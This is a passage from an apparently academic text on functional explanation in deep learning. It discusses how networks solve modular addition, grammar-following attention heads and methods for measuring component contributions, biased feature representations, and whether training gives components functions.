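Networks trained on the same task can also use waves in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. They call the procedure that Nanda and colleagues found the Clock. The Clock has to multiply a wave for one input by a wave for the other, which an attention layer can do. In networks whose attention was fixed at a constant value, they found another procedure, which they called the Pizza.

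The Pizza takes the point halfway between the two inputs on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 2 and 4. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, which is on the same line through the centre but on the other side. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock, so the line the midpoint lies on identifies the answer. Finding that line requires absolute values instead of multiplication, and ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily.

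The Pizza method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but pairs that are nearly opposite still get weak scores. The Pizza's score is the Clock's score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. Zhong and colleagues used this factor to distinguish the two procedures. When they isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent.

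They then trained many networks with attention ranging from constant to fully variable. Networks with weak attention mostly learned the Pizza and those with strong attention mostly learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues suggest that extra width helps the other layers more than it helps attention.

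That explanation is sensible and has roughly the right form for a functional explanation, since the data stay the same and the model family changes. But it still lacks the comparison claim, which would require showing that the Pizza gives a lower J than the Clock when attention is weak and a higher J when attention is strong. The margin theorem can't settle this, because its network has no attention layer.

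Some researchers doubt that the difference is fundamental. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that neurons from Pizza and Clock networks look much the same after the inputs are suitably reordered, and argues that both implement one more abstract algorithm. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the networks all compute the same map, from pairs of positions on a circle to a single position, but through different intermediate steps. If so, one explanation may cover what the procedures share, but why a network learns one rather than another still needs a separate explanation.

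Waves are also less universal than the earlier results suggest. Of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect validation accuracy, only 34 per cent had embeddings that passed their test for circles. With two, three or four layers, the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. Other networks arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. The test is strict, so some networks that failed it may still rely largely on waves. Even so, an explanation of why networks use waves has to specify which networks it covers.

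### How training selects a frequency

Waves have a large margin, but that alone doesn't show that gradient descent will find them. Wang and colleagues instead started from statistics of the training data and worked out how the gradient changes small random weights, without assuming that the solution consists of waves.

Adding a fixed number a shifts every answer by a places. Waves are the patterns that a shift leaves unchanged except for their phase. As a result, the different frequencies within a neuron grow almost independently at first. The strength of a frequency in u grows in proportion to the product of its strengths in v and w, while weight decay shrinks it at a steady rate. A frequency that starts out stronger therefore grows faster. In some neurons, one frequency grows faster than decay shrinks it and soon dominates. In most, decay outpaces the growth of every frequency, and the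 neuron's weights shrink towards zero. The derivation is approximate and applies only to small weights, but it gives the attainment claim a basis that the margin theorem doesn't provide.

It also helps to explain why a neuron has frequency 14 rather than 15. On the complete table with a prime modulus, a network with frequency 15 can do exactly as well on the objective as one with frequency 14, because multiplying every number by the same constant rearranges the frequencies but leaves the addition table correct. In the analysis by He and colleagues, the neuron ends up with the frequency that starts with the greatest strength and the best-matched phases.

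This symmetry disappears if the inputs themselves contain some frequencies more strongly than others. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, represented the number a by a fixed pattern of p values, shifted by a places. Given two such shifted patterns, the network has to output the pattern shifted by the sum. (The usual input, with a single 1, is the special case in which all frequencies are equally strong.)

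In one experiment with p = 20, the pattern was a sum of waves with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in order from strongest to weakest, with long plateaus between sudden drops in the loss. Learning a wave lowers the loss by its squared strength divided by p, so the loss should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero.

The order in which the waves appear depends on how fast the neurons grow. Every neuron starts out very small, and the pull on it towards a frequency is proportional to the cube of that frequency's strength in the pattern. Other things being equal, a wave half as strong takes about eight times as long to appear. Kunin and colleagues derived this for neurons that square their input and have very small starting weights, assuming that neurons of the same frequency become active together.

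All three waves lower the loss, so comparing finished networks doesn't reveal the order in which the waves were learned. But the order matters if training ends early. A network stopped on the last plateau lacks frequency 5, so the attainment claim fails, as it did for the spam filter after one step. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) extends the approach to related tasks and notes that a network may never learn a frequency that is too weak in the input.

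### Questions that only one account answers

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) hope that theories of training will become the physics of deep learning and mechanistic interpretability its biology. The two already answer different questions about networks trained on modular addition.

Predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing its mechanism. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embedding of a Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at particular differences between the two inputs, as the midpoint calculation implies. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, while a Clock network reduced to three circles still got every sum right. The margin theorem can't predict any of these failures because it compares complete networks. Measuring how far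 a network has progressed towards generalising while its test accuracy is still low also requires knowing the mechanism, because one has to know which waves to look for.

The functional account helps us predict what the network would have learned under a different penalty or from a different input pattern, which we can't find out by tracing the finished weights. It implies that under the cubic penalty a neuron with two frequencies would waste part of its weight, and that squared weights increase the penalty for extra frequencies. Together with the training dynamics, it also implies that doubling the strength of one wave in the input should make the network learn that wave sooner.

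## Why does a language model have attention heads that follow grammar?

Researchers could prove which weights do best under a given objective for modular addition, but nobody can do this for a model trained on ordinary text. Claims about what a component of such a model contributes to the objective therefore depend on experiments, and different experiments can support different conclusions about the same component.

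### How a head can follow grammar

A transformer turns each word of a text into a vector and updates these vectors layer by layer. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to collect information for each word from other words. For each word, a head gives every word in the text a positive attention weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and mixes information from the words in these proportions.

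Some attention heads usually give the most weight to a word that is grammatically related to the current one. In "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may link the adjective "ugly" to its noun, "nests", and another may link the verb "builds" to its object, also "nests". Researchers have found such heads in BERT, a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. They have also found that removing heads of this kind from a trained model does more damage than removing others.

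In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) considered this weak evidence that grammar-following heads matter, since the heads could be a side effect of training. Across 25 BERT models with different random seeds, they found no correlation between how closely the heads followed grammar and either the loss or the model's grammatical ability. But presumably all 25 models had such heads, so the lack of correlation bears on why the heads follow grammar somewhat more closely in some models than in others, and bears little on why models have them at all.

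### When the heads appear

Chen and colleagues trained a 12-layer BERT model from three random seeds and measured it repeatedly during training. For each type of grammatical relation, they picked the head whose largest attention weight most often pointed to the right word. They counted how often the chosen heads were right in 1,000 newspaper articles. They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

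In all three runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. At the start of this fall, the heads' tendency to follow grammar rose abruptly, and it soon levelled off. The loss kept falling, and then the model's grammatical ability rose sharply. We would expect this order if the heads made the ability possible, but some other change in the network could have produced both.

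### Suppressing and promoting the heads

To test this, Chen and colleagues changed the training objective:

J = prediction loss + λ × (sum of the attention between grammatically linked words)

For each linked pair, the added term uses the largest attention weight that any head gives the pair in each direction. A positive λ penalises grammar-following heads and a negative λ rewards them. The table shows results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. The reported loss excludes the added term. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which the researchers trained each model further.

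| Training | Prediction loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Heads suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Heads promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Heads suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing these heads throughout training tests why the model has them rather than none. All the other weights could adapt to the heads' absence, but the loss was still 0.25 higher, which means the ordinary model typically gave the hidden word about 28 per cent more probability. This supports the comparison claim, but it doesn't show that grammatical ability is impossible without the heads, because the suppressed models still scored well above chance on BLiMP. Chen and colleagues describe the heads as necessary for handling complex grammar, but also say that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of it.

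The intervention may also have made it harder for the models to use nearby words, which could explain some of the extra loss. Grammatically linked words are often close together, and attention in the suppressed models depended less on distance. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause may be a pattern closely related to the heads they measured. In their favour, when they shifted the time at which the heads appeared, the rise in grammatical ability still came afterwards.

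Promotion instead compares the usual amount of grammar-following attention with a larger amount. The larger amount lowered the loss early in training but left it much higher by 100,000 steps, so the objective favours having these heads only up to a point. BLiMP scores were unchanged, so the extra attention to grammar didn't improve the model's grammar.

### Suppressing the heads for part of training

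To test why the heads appear when they do rather than later, researchers temporarily suppressed them with a penalty. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the heads appeared sooner once the penalty was removed, and the loss at 100,000 steps was 0.02 lower than with ordinary training. That small advantage came from the best of several durations the researchers tried, and it disappeared with longer training. Still, an early start evidently didn't help the model in the long run.

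Chen and colleagues think the heads compete with another way of predicting words. When they trained models with the heads suppressed, the loss began to fall quickly at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. These models first got better at predicting words from long stretches of text, and only later from short ones. This suggests they relied on the general content of a passage rather than local grammar, although the evidence is indirect.

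If the suppression lasted much longer, the heads never appeared in the usual sudden way, even after the researchers removed the penalty. The objective was now the same as in ordinary training, but the loss remained significantly higher. The models were worst when the researchers ended the suppression while the other strategy was just developing. In these runs the comparison claim is still plausible, but the attainment claim fails because training no longer reached an arrangement that would have lowered the loss. Whether a model develops these heads depends on what it has already learned as well as on the objective.

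### Switching off part of a finished model

Retraining a language model for every component would take a lot of compute, so researchers more often use ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component of a trained model. They might replace a head's output with zeros or with its output on a different text. They then compare the trained model with and without the head. The other weights stay the same, but later layers receive a different input and can respond differently.

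In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this response in a 7-billion-parameter language model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated whole layers one at a time. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next word. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer is ablated and later layers respond.

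The total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. Often, a later attention layer added more to the score after the ablation. Some later non-attention layers, which normally reduce the preferred word's score, also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of what the ablation had removed, so a layer that adds 10 points to the score would seem to contribute only 3.

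This compensation happens without any retraining. In the two-word spam filter, by contrast, the weight on "winner" could replace the one on "free" only after training had adjusted it. It isn't clear why a network should have such backups. Dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, might explain them, but this network was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent sometimes breaks components, which would make backups useful during training. They studied only whole layers of one model, so we can't infer from their figures how much compensation to expect for a single grammar-following head.

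Ablation can overstate a component's importance as well as understate it. Suppose a head was useful early in training and no longer is, but a later layer still subtracts the head's usual output. Removing the head leaves the subtraction in place, which makes the predictions worse. Chen and colleagues raise this possibility and compare such a head to the human tailbone. A large effect therefore doesn't prove that the head does anything useful.

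### Estimating the effect of removing a weight

Even ablation is slow if one has to repeat it for millions of weights. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated the effect of removing each weight from the shape of the objective around the trained values. If a weight w changes by a small amount δ, the objective changes by approximately

slope × δ + ½ × curvature × δ²

The curvature says how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. At a minimum the slope is zero, and removing the weight means setting δ = −w. The estimated rise in the objective is therefore

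½ × curvature × w²

A weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 4 gives 0.02, and a weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 0.1 gives 0.0125. The smaller weight matters more because the objective rises much more steeply around it.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the estimate on a network with 2,578 parameters that recognised handwritten digits. Removing the weights with the lowest estimates raised the objective much less than removing the smallest weights. The predicted rise was close to the actual one until they had removed about 800 parameters, or 30 per cent. When they retrained the network afterwards, they could remove about 1,500 parameters with almost no change in performance.

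The estimate assumes that training has reached a minimum, that the curvature stays constant between w and zero, and that the effects of removing several weights add up. The last assumption fails when the effect of removing one weight depends on whether another is present. In the heartbeat example, the model computed x₁ − x₂ to recover a signal from two recordings. The estimate is exactly right for removing either weight alone, which raises the average squared error by 2 for x₁ and by 1 for x₂. But removing both raises it by only 1, rather than the sum of 3, because x₂ has nothing to correct once x₁ is gone.

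*Second order derivatives for network pruning* (Hassibi and Stork, 1992) argues that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights. Its method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, uses the curvature of the error for combinations of weights and adjusts the remaining weights after each removal. For x₂ in the heartbeat example, it gives 0.5, the rise in error when the other coefficient can readjust, instead of 1.

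Engineers still use the simpler estimate. *EfficientLLM* (2025) uses a version of it to choose which parts of a language model to remove during training, and *S³* (2026) adds it up over blocks of weights. One could also add it up over all of an attention head's weights, but the sum would leave out the interactions between those weights, which are likely to be strong.

### Dividing the fall in loss among parameters

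None of these tests on a finished model shows how its components affected the loss during training. Loss Change Allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, introduced, divides each change in the training loss among the parameters that moved. A parameter's share in one training step is approximately

slope of the loss for that parameter × change in the parameter

A parameter's share is negative if its movement helped to lower the loss and positive if it helped to raise it. The spam filter's first step moved w from 0 to 0.3. The slope at the start was −0.3, so the formula gives a share of −0.09. The loss fell by only 0.079, because the slope became less steep along the way. Lan and colleagues correct for this by also measuring the slope in the middle and at the end of the step, which makes the figure in this example right to three decimal places. With this correction, the shares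 of all the parameters add up almost exactly to the total change in loss.

They applied the method to small networks that classified handwritten digits or photographs. On average, only 50 to 58 per cent of the parameters with any effect helped in a given step. Most parameters helped in about half of the steps and hurt in the other half. In one ResNet, a parameter reversed direction about once every seven steps. The loss still fell because the helpful movements slightly outweighed the harmful ones.

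When a ResNet was trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary gradient descent on small batches, changes to the first and last layers raised the loss over the course of training, while changes to every other layer lowered it. This pattern held over ten runs. In simpler networks trained on handwritten digits, changes to every layer lowered the loss, so the pattern isn't a general rule about first and last layers.

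Lan and colleagues then froze each of the two layers at its random starting values. Freezing the first layer didn't improve the network, because the other layers helped less. When they froze the last layer instead, the other layers also helped less, but the final training loss was lower than usual. The researchers suspected that the last layer was reacting too late to changes in the others. Training used momentum, so each step also depended on earlier slopes. Reducing the momentum for the last layer made it help, but neighbouring layers began to hurt. A parameter's share of the credit therefore depends on what the other parameters are doing, and we can't infer from it how training would have gone without that parameter.

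The method also gives a component credit only for changing during training. A frozen last layer therefore gets a share of exactly zero, even though the network can't produce any answer without it. The method does record whether changes in a component lowered the loss in the past, which is the kind of history that matters for selected effects. It would take a great deal of computation for a large language model, because it needs the slope of the loss on the whole training set at every step.

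### Measuring how a head depends on the data

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a component would respond if the training data changed slightly, for example to include a little more computer code or legal text. The paper calls this response a susceptibility, and it can be estimated without retraining the model.

To measure a head's susceptibility for a particular next-word prediction, Baker and colleagues make many small random changes to the head's weights around their trained values, with changes that raise the average loss being less likely. For each change, they record how much the average loss rises and how the loss on that prediction differs from the average. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of these two quantities. They prove that it equals, up to a constant factor, the head's response to giving that kind of prediction slightly more weight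 in the data.

A model with a single weight shows what the number means. Let v be the weight's distance from its trained value, and suppose that the average loss rises by ½av² and the loss on one prediction rises by ½bv². If the random changes follow a bell curve with variance σ², the susceptibility is

−½a(b − a)σ⁴

The susceptibility is negative if b is larger than a, which means that this prediction depends on the weight more than average. Baker and colleagues say that a head with a negative susceptibility "expresses" a continuation and a head with a positive one "suppresses" it. The word "suppresses" can be misleading, because a positive value in this example only means that the prediction depends on the weight less than average.

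Researchers measured susceptibilities for the 16 attention heads of a small language model with 3 million parameters and looked for the main patterns of variation. The largest pattern was nearly the same for every head and reflected where words begin and end. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The next pattern was far smaller, but it separated the five heads of the model's induction circuit from the rest. An induction circuit continues repeated sequences, so that after "the cat" has appeared once, the model predicts "cat" after another "the". Earlier researchers had identified these five heads by other methods. The same separation appeared in four separately trained models.

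This agreement is good evidence that susceptibilities contain information about what heads do. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the change in loss after ablation, so the two methods measure different things. Baker and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on how well their procedure samples nearby weights, which nobody yet understands well.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) later followed the same small model through training in *Embryology of a Language Model*. They saw the induction circuit form and found a previously unnoticed group of responses to spaces and line breaks. *Patterning* (2026) used susceptibilities to decide how much each training example should count. Training a small language model on the reweighted data made the induction circuit form earlier or later. This is closer to the experiments on grammar-following heads, because it changes what training rewards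 and then checks whether the component changes. The method relies on a version of the attainment claim, since it assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions the statistical theory favours.

### Present contribution, past contribution and need

A component can lower the loss now without being needed, because training might have produced something else that worked equally well. It can also have lowered the loss earlier and do nothing useful now. The tests therefore support different conclusions:

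| Test | What it compares | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The finished model with and without the component | Present contribution, if one allows for compensation and disruption |
| Optimal Brain Damage | The same, estimated from curvature | Present contribution of single weights |
| Susceptibilities | Small changes to the component, on different predictions | Which predictions depend on it now |
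| Loss Change Allocation | The loss before and after each training step | Past contribution of changes in its weights |
| Suppression throughout training | Models trained with and without the component | How far training needs it to reach a low loss |
| Temporary suppression | Models that could develop it at different times | Whether training needs it at a particular stage |

The best-supported claim about grammar-following heads is that models need them. Models that couldn't develop them had a clearly higher loss, even though they found partial substitutes. Removing the heads from trained models does damage, which suggests that they also contribute after training, but some of the damage could come from disrupting later layers. Their contribution during training is less certain. The loss fell steeply as the heads formed, but other weights were changing too, and Chen and colleagues didn't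 measure how much of the fall was due to the heads.

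## Why is one feature represented more strongly than an equally useful one?

The loss can require a network to compute something without determining how much of the network's internal activity represents it. Suppose a network has to answer two unrelated yes-or-no questions about every input, and the loss penalizes mistakes on both equally. After training, it may answer both perfectly even though one answer accounts for ten times as much of the activity in its last hidden layer as the other.

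### An easy feature and a hard one

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied this question with artificial data, so they knew which features each network had to compute. In their simplest experiment, the input was a list of random zeros and ones. The network had to output an easy feature, the value of one particular entry, and a hard feature, whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The remaining entries were noise. The network had four hidden layers, with 64 neurons in the last, and learned to compute both features perfectly on new inputs.

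The two features are equally useful for lowering the loss. The answer for each is "yes" half the time, and neither gives any information about the other. A network without one of them could do no better than predict a probability of 0.5 for that output, and the loss there would rise from nearly 0 to 0.69.

To measure how strongly a network represents a feature, the researchers used linear regression to predict the activity of the network's hidden neurons from the feature's value, and calculated the share of the variance it explained. A follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent.

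The network still uses the hard feature despite representing it weakly. When Lampinen and colleagues pushed the hidden activity along the direction for either feature, they could reverse the network's answer about that feature on every test input without changing its answers about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller push. But anyone who studies a network by its largest patterns of activity could easily miss the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the two largest patterns, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one.

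### Two weights that multiply

A simple property of ReLU neurons shows how the loss can leave the strength of a feature open. Suppose a neuron receives an input x through a weight of 4 and passes its activity on through a weight of 1. Since ReLU only cuts off negative totals, the neuron contributes

1 × ReLU(4x) = 4 × ReLU(x) = 2 × ReLU(2x)

Weights of 2 and 2 therefore give the same output for every x. More generally, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, doesn't change the network's output.

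The neuron's activity is twice as large with an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1 as it is when both weights are 2, so its variance is four times as large. If one neuron carries the easy feature with weights of 4 and 1, another carries the hard feature with weights of 1 and 4, and the signals reaching them vary equally, then the easy feature accounts for 16/17 of the two neurons' total variance, or 94 per cent. If the neurons swap weights, the easy feature's share falls to 6 per cent, although the loss stays the same.

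Weight decay penalizes weights of 4 and 1 more than weights of 2 and 2. The squares of 4 and 1 add up to 17, while those of 2 and 2 add up to 8, the smallest possible sum for two weights whose product is 4. So if the developers used weight decay, the objective explains why the weights are 2 and 2. Without weight decay, the starting weights explain the split, as they did for duplicated inputs in linear regression. If the training steps are very small, the difference between the two squared weights then stays constant, so a neuron ends at 4 and 1 only if that difference was 15 from the start.

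This answers only one narrow question about the weights. Their product is 4 rather than 3 mainly because of the data and the loss. It is still unclear why the model uses one neuron rather than several, because four neurons with weights of 1 and 1 each give the same total output as one neuron with weights of 2 and 2, and the squared weights add up to 8 in both cases.

It is harder to say whether a penalty would favour a stronger easy feature. In the free-feature model used to explain neural collapse, the two features here are interchangeable, and the best arrangement represents them equally strongly. But that model leaves out the earlier layers, which must do more computation to extract the hard feature. A penalty on those layers might favour representing the features unequally. Testing this would require comparing the objective value of an ordinary network with that of one forced to represent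 both features equally, which Lampinen and colleagues did not do. They do report that the gap generally persists under weight decay, so it isn't just an imbalance that the penalty would remove.

The rescaling argument also doesn't explain why the easy feature gets the larger share. Networks with tanh neurons, which can't be rescaled in this way, had only slightly smaller gaps.

### Ease and order of learning

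The networks learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later, as we would expect from gradient descent. The easy feature matches one entry of the input, so strengthening the connection to that entry lowers the loss straight away. The hard feature is whether four entries have an odd sum, and even knowing three of them leaves the odds at 50:50. The gradient for learning it is therefore very small until the network has begun to combine all four.

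Lampinen and colleagues separated the effect of learning order from that of difficulty by training some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, and then on both features. This narrowed the gap, although the easy feature was still represented more strongly. The final objective was the same as in ordinary training, so it can't explain why these networks had a smaller gap.

The rest of the gap has to do with the number of ways to compute a hard feature. In a simpler case, a network can tell whether exactly one of two entries is 1 by checking that at least one is 1 and that they aren't both 1. It can also check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first". The two methods use different intermediate signals, and a regression on the final answer misses much of the activity that goes into them. Counting all activity that depended on the four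 relevant entries eliminated the gap when the network had learned the hard feature first, but the gap remained large when the network had learned both features together.

The easy feature's share of the activity kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was getting better at the hard feature. This growth still lacks an explanation. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that there is some cooperative pressure between the two features, but don't say how it works.

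Other properties of the training set-up also affect a feature's strength. Features present in only 10 per cent of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in half. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, since a yes-or-no property present in 10 per cent of examples has only 36 per cent of the variance of one present in half. In transformers that output several features one after another, the earlier ones were generally stronger.

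The feature learned first isn't always the one represented most strongly. Lampinen and colleagues trained two kinds of image network to report the colour, texture and shape of an object. Both learned colour first. Colour dominated in the plain convolutional networks, but in the ResNets shape soon overtook it. When the images contained other objects as well, colour and texture dominated in the ResNets. Even in the simple networks with an easy and a hard feature, the hard feature ended up slightly stronger with some optimisers and a moderate amount of dropout. Learning order is a well-tested cause of the gap in the simple networks, but it can't fully explain the gap in every design.

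### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that produce the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the most appealing ones. The program then combined and randomly altered the networks that generated the chosen pictures to make the next 15, occasionally adding neurons or connections. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published. One line of descent led to the skull, though the site had never set it as a target.

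To obtain the second network, Kumar and colleagues first rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same thing. They then randomised its weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The resulting picture looks identical to the skull network's.

Because the input is a position, one can also display each hidden neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are a disorderly patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. When the researchers varied single weights in the bred network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, whereas changing a weight in the trained network only distorted the picture.

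Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network do work that one reusable part could do, such as drawing both halves of a symmetrical face. It is entangled because features affect one another even though they could vary independently.

The training objective can't explain why the trained network is a patchwork inside rather than symmetrical. The bred network supplied the target colours, and its weights fit the same layered architecture, so its loss is exactly zero and the trained network's loss can't be lower.

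Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetrical pictures came first, then something like a face, and finally the skull, so each new picture could build on the regularities of earlier ones. The network trained by gradient descent had the skull as its target from the start. This explanation is plausible, but less well supported than the role of learning order in the easy and hard features, because the two skull networks differ in much more than order. One grew gradually through random changes and human choices, while the other had its full size from the beginning. Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley had earlier used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets, and the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This is limited evidence that having a fixed target matters more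 than the difference between evolution and gradient descent.

Another possible explanation is that the visitors' choices led to the orderly internals. Picbreeder made new pictures by randomly changing weights, so a network was more likely to leave descendants if its altered copies still looked good. Varying single weights tests almost the same ability to produce good pictures after a change. If this is right, the orderly internals have a functional explanation after all, but one based on what visitors liked rather than on a training loss.

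### How strong is the evidence from the skull?

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether the trained network is as orderly as the bred one when combinations of neurons are examined instead of single ones. They examined the main patterns of activity in each layer, and also changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorderly, and the bred one still varied in meaningful ways.

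Even so, untidy activity doesn't prove that a computation is untidy. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The calculation is systematic, but the intermediate results look like nonsense. Trained networks are unlikely to do anything so elaborate, but the experiments that changed weights are still better evidence than the pictures of neurons, because they show what each network does when its weights change.

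*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) accepts the idea of fractured representations and restates it in terms of symmetry. Two networks can be equivalent in their outputs but not in how they respond to interventions. In the two-weight neuron, for example, adding 1 to the neuron's activity raises the output by 1 if the outgoing weight is 1, and by 2 if that weight is 2.

The main weakness is that the evidence covers only three pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple), and that the researchers judged the networks' organisation largely by eye. They also suspect that large language models are fractured, but they have little evidence for this. Given three attempts at each problem, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but as the skull example shows, we can't determine from correct answers whether a model has one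 procedure for adding or several.

### When does training unify a network?

The philosopher David Freeborn gives a more general argument for expecting patchworks. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), he argues that deep learning systems often understand their subject, but only in a weakly unified way. *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* (2026) tries to explain why. He compares a patchwork network to a student who has memorised many sums, and a unified one to a student who has learned the rule for addition.

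His argument has three steps. First, patchwork solutions are available, because a large network can fit the data in many ways and can even memorise random labels. Second, they are easy to find, because gradient descent makes small local improvements and can fit one region of the data at a time without learning what the regions have in common. Third, they are stable, because once the predictions are good enough, the loss provides little or no pressure to reorganise. In terms of the comparison and attainment claims, a unified solution often doesn't have a lower loss, and even where it does, training may reach another solution first.

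Freeborn concludes that a network will usually become unified only if something strongly favours simple solutions and the subject has a simple regularity that the network can represent. Modular addition with weight decay meets both conditions, and the waves replaced memorised answers in that case. He contrasts this with ordinary arithmetic in language models, where researchers have found a collection of rules of thumb, some of them implemented by neurons that respond to numbers within a certain range.

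The weight-decay experiments on modular addition support the first condition well. The comparison with language models is weaker evidence because several things differ at once. Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of a much larger task, and they often receive numbers broken into pieces. Developers also commonly train them with weight decay, so a penalty alone isn't enough to produce a simple solution. Freeborn says that these models have no pressure towards simplicity that is specific to arithmetic, but such pressure is difficult to measure independently of whether a simple solution appears.

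He presents his thesis as a tendency and acknowledges that designers can make patchworks less available by building a symmetry into the network. His conditions also don't determine which unified solution will appear, since networks trained on modular addition can combine their waves in different ways. The skull would be a convenient test because it has an obvious regularity. One could train the same network with different amounts of weight decay and see whether symmetry ever appears before the output. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls instead, which might favor representing symmetry only once.

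### Questions the objective can still answer

A defender of functional explanation can reply that it was never meant to explain everything. Biologists explain the heart by its pumping, even though this doesn't explain why it thumps. In the same way, the objective can explain why a network represents the hard feature at all, even if it doesn't explain why that feature accounts for only 5 per cent of the variance.

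This reply is fair if defenders decide which properties the objective should explain before an explanation fails, and the comparison claim gives them a way to do so. By this standard, the objective clearly shouldn't be expected to explain the patchwork skull, because the patchwork has no lower loss than the orderly network. The unequal features are a less certain case, because they are equally useful for lowering the loss but nobody has calculated what a penalty would favour.

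Learning order also depends partly on the objective. Networks learn the easy feature first because the loss initially has a steeper slope in that direction. The objective's slope during training therefore helps to explain the inequality, even if the inequality gives the finished network no advantage. This explanation identifies a cause of the larger share of activity but doesn't show that it serves a purpose. The explanation also depends on the starting weights and the order of the training tasks, which aren't in the formula for J.

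We can answer some precise questions well if we consider the training order and starting weights as well as the objective. If two networks had the same final training task but one has a smaller gap in how strongly it represents its features, its developers may have taught it the hard feature first. If a neuron in a network without weight decay has weights of 4 and 1 rather than 2 and 2, its starting weights may explain why. We can test both explanations by changing the order or the starting weights and retraining.

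The strength of a feature can also affect later training, even when it made no difference to the original loss. Lampinen and colleagues used the hidden activity of their trained networks as the input to new classifiers. The easy and hard features predicted the new label equally well, but when both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. The reason is that the easy feature was represented more strongly in the earlier network, since the new data favour neither feature. Similarly, in the earlier example of a person's height in metres and centimetres, the linear model relied more on the input with the larger numbers.

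## Does training give a component a function in the strict sense?

A network's training history can shape its components even when the final objective is the same, as the order of learning did for easy and hard features. For philosophers who define functions as selected effects, history also determines whether a component has a function at all. On their view, a component has the function of lowering the loss only if some process kept it because it had lowered the loss. Some training procedures do keep components for this reason, but it is less clear whether gradient descent does.

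### From Wright to selected effects

On Wright's analysis, a thing has the function of producing an effect if it is there because it produces that effect, and if the effect is a consequence of its being there. The heart's pumping meets both conditions, but its thumping meets only the second.

Under these conditions, too many effects qualify as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, repeats Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose. The leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning repairers isn't the leak's function.

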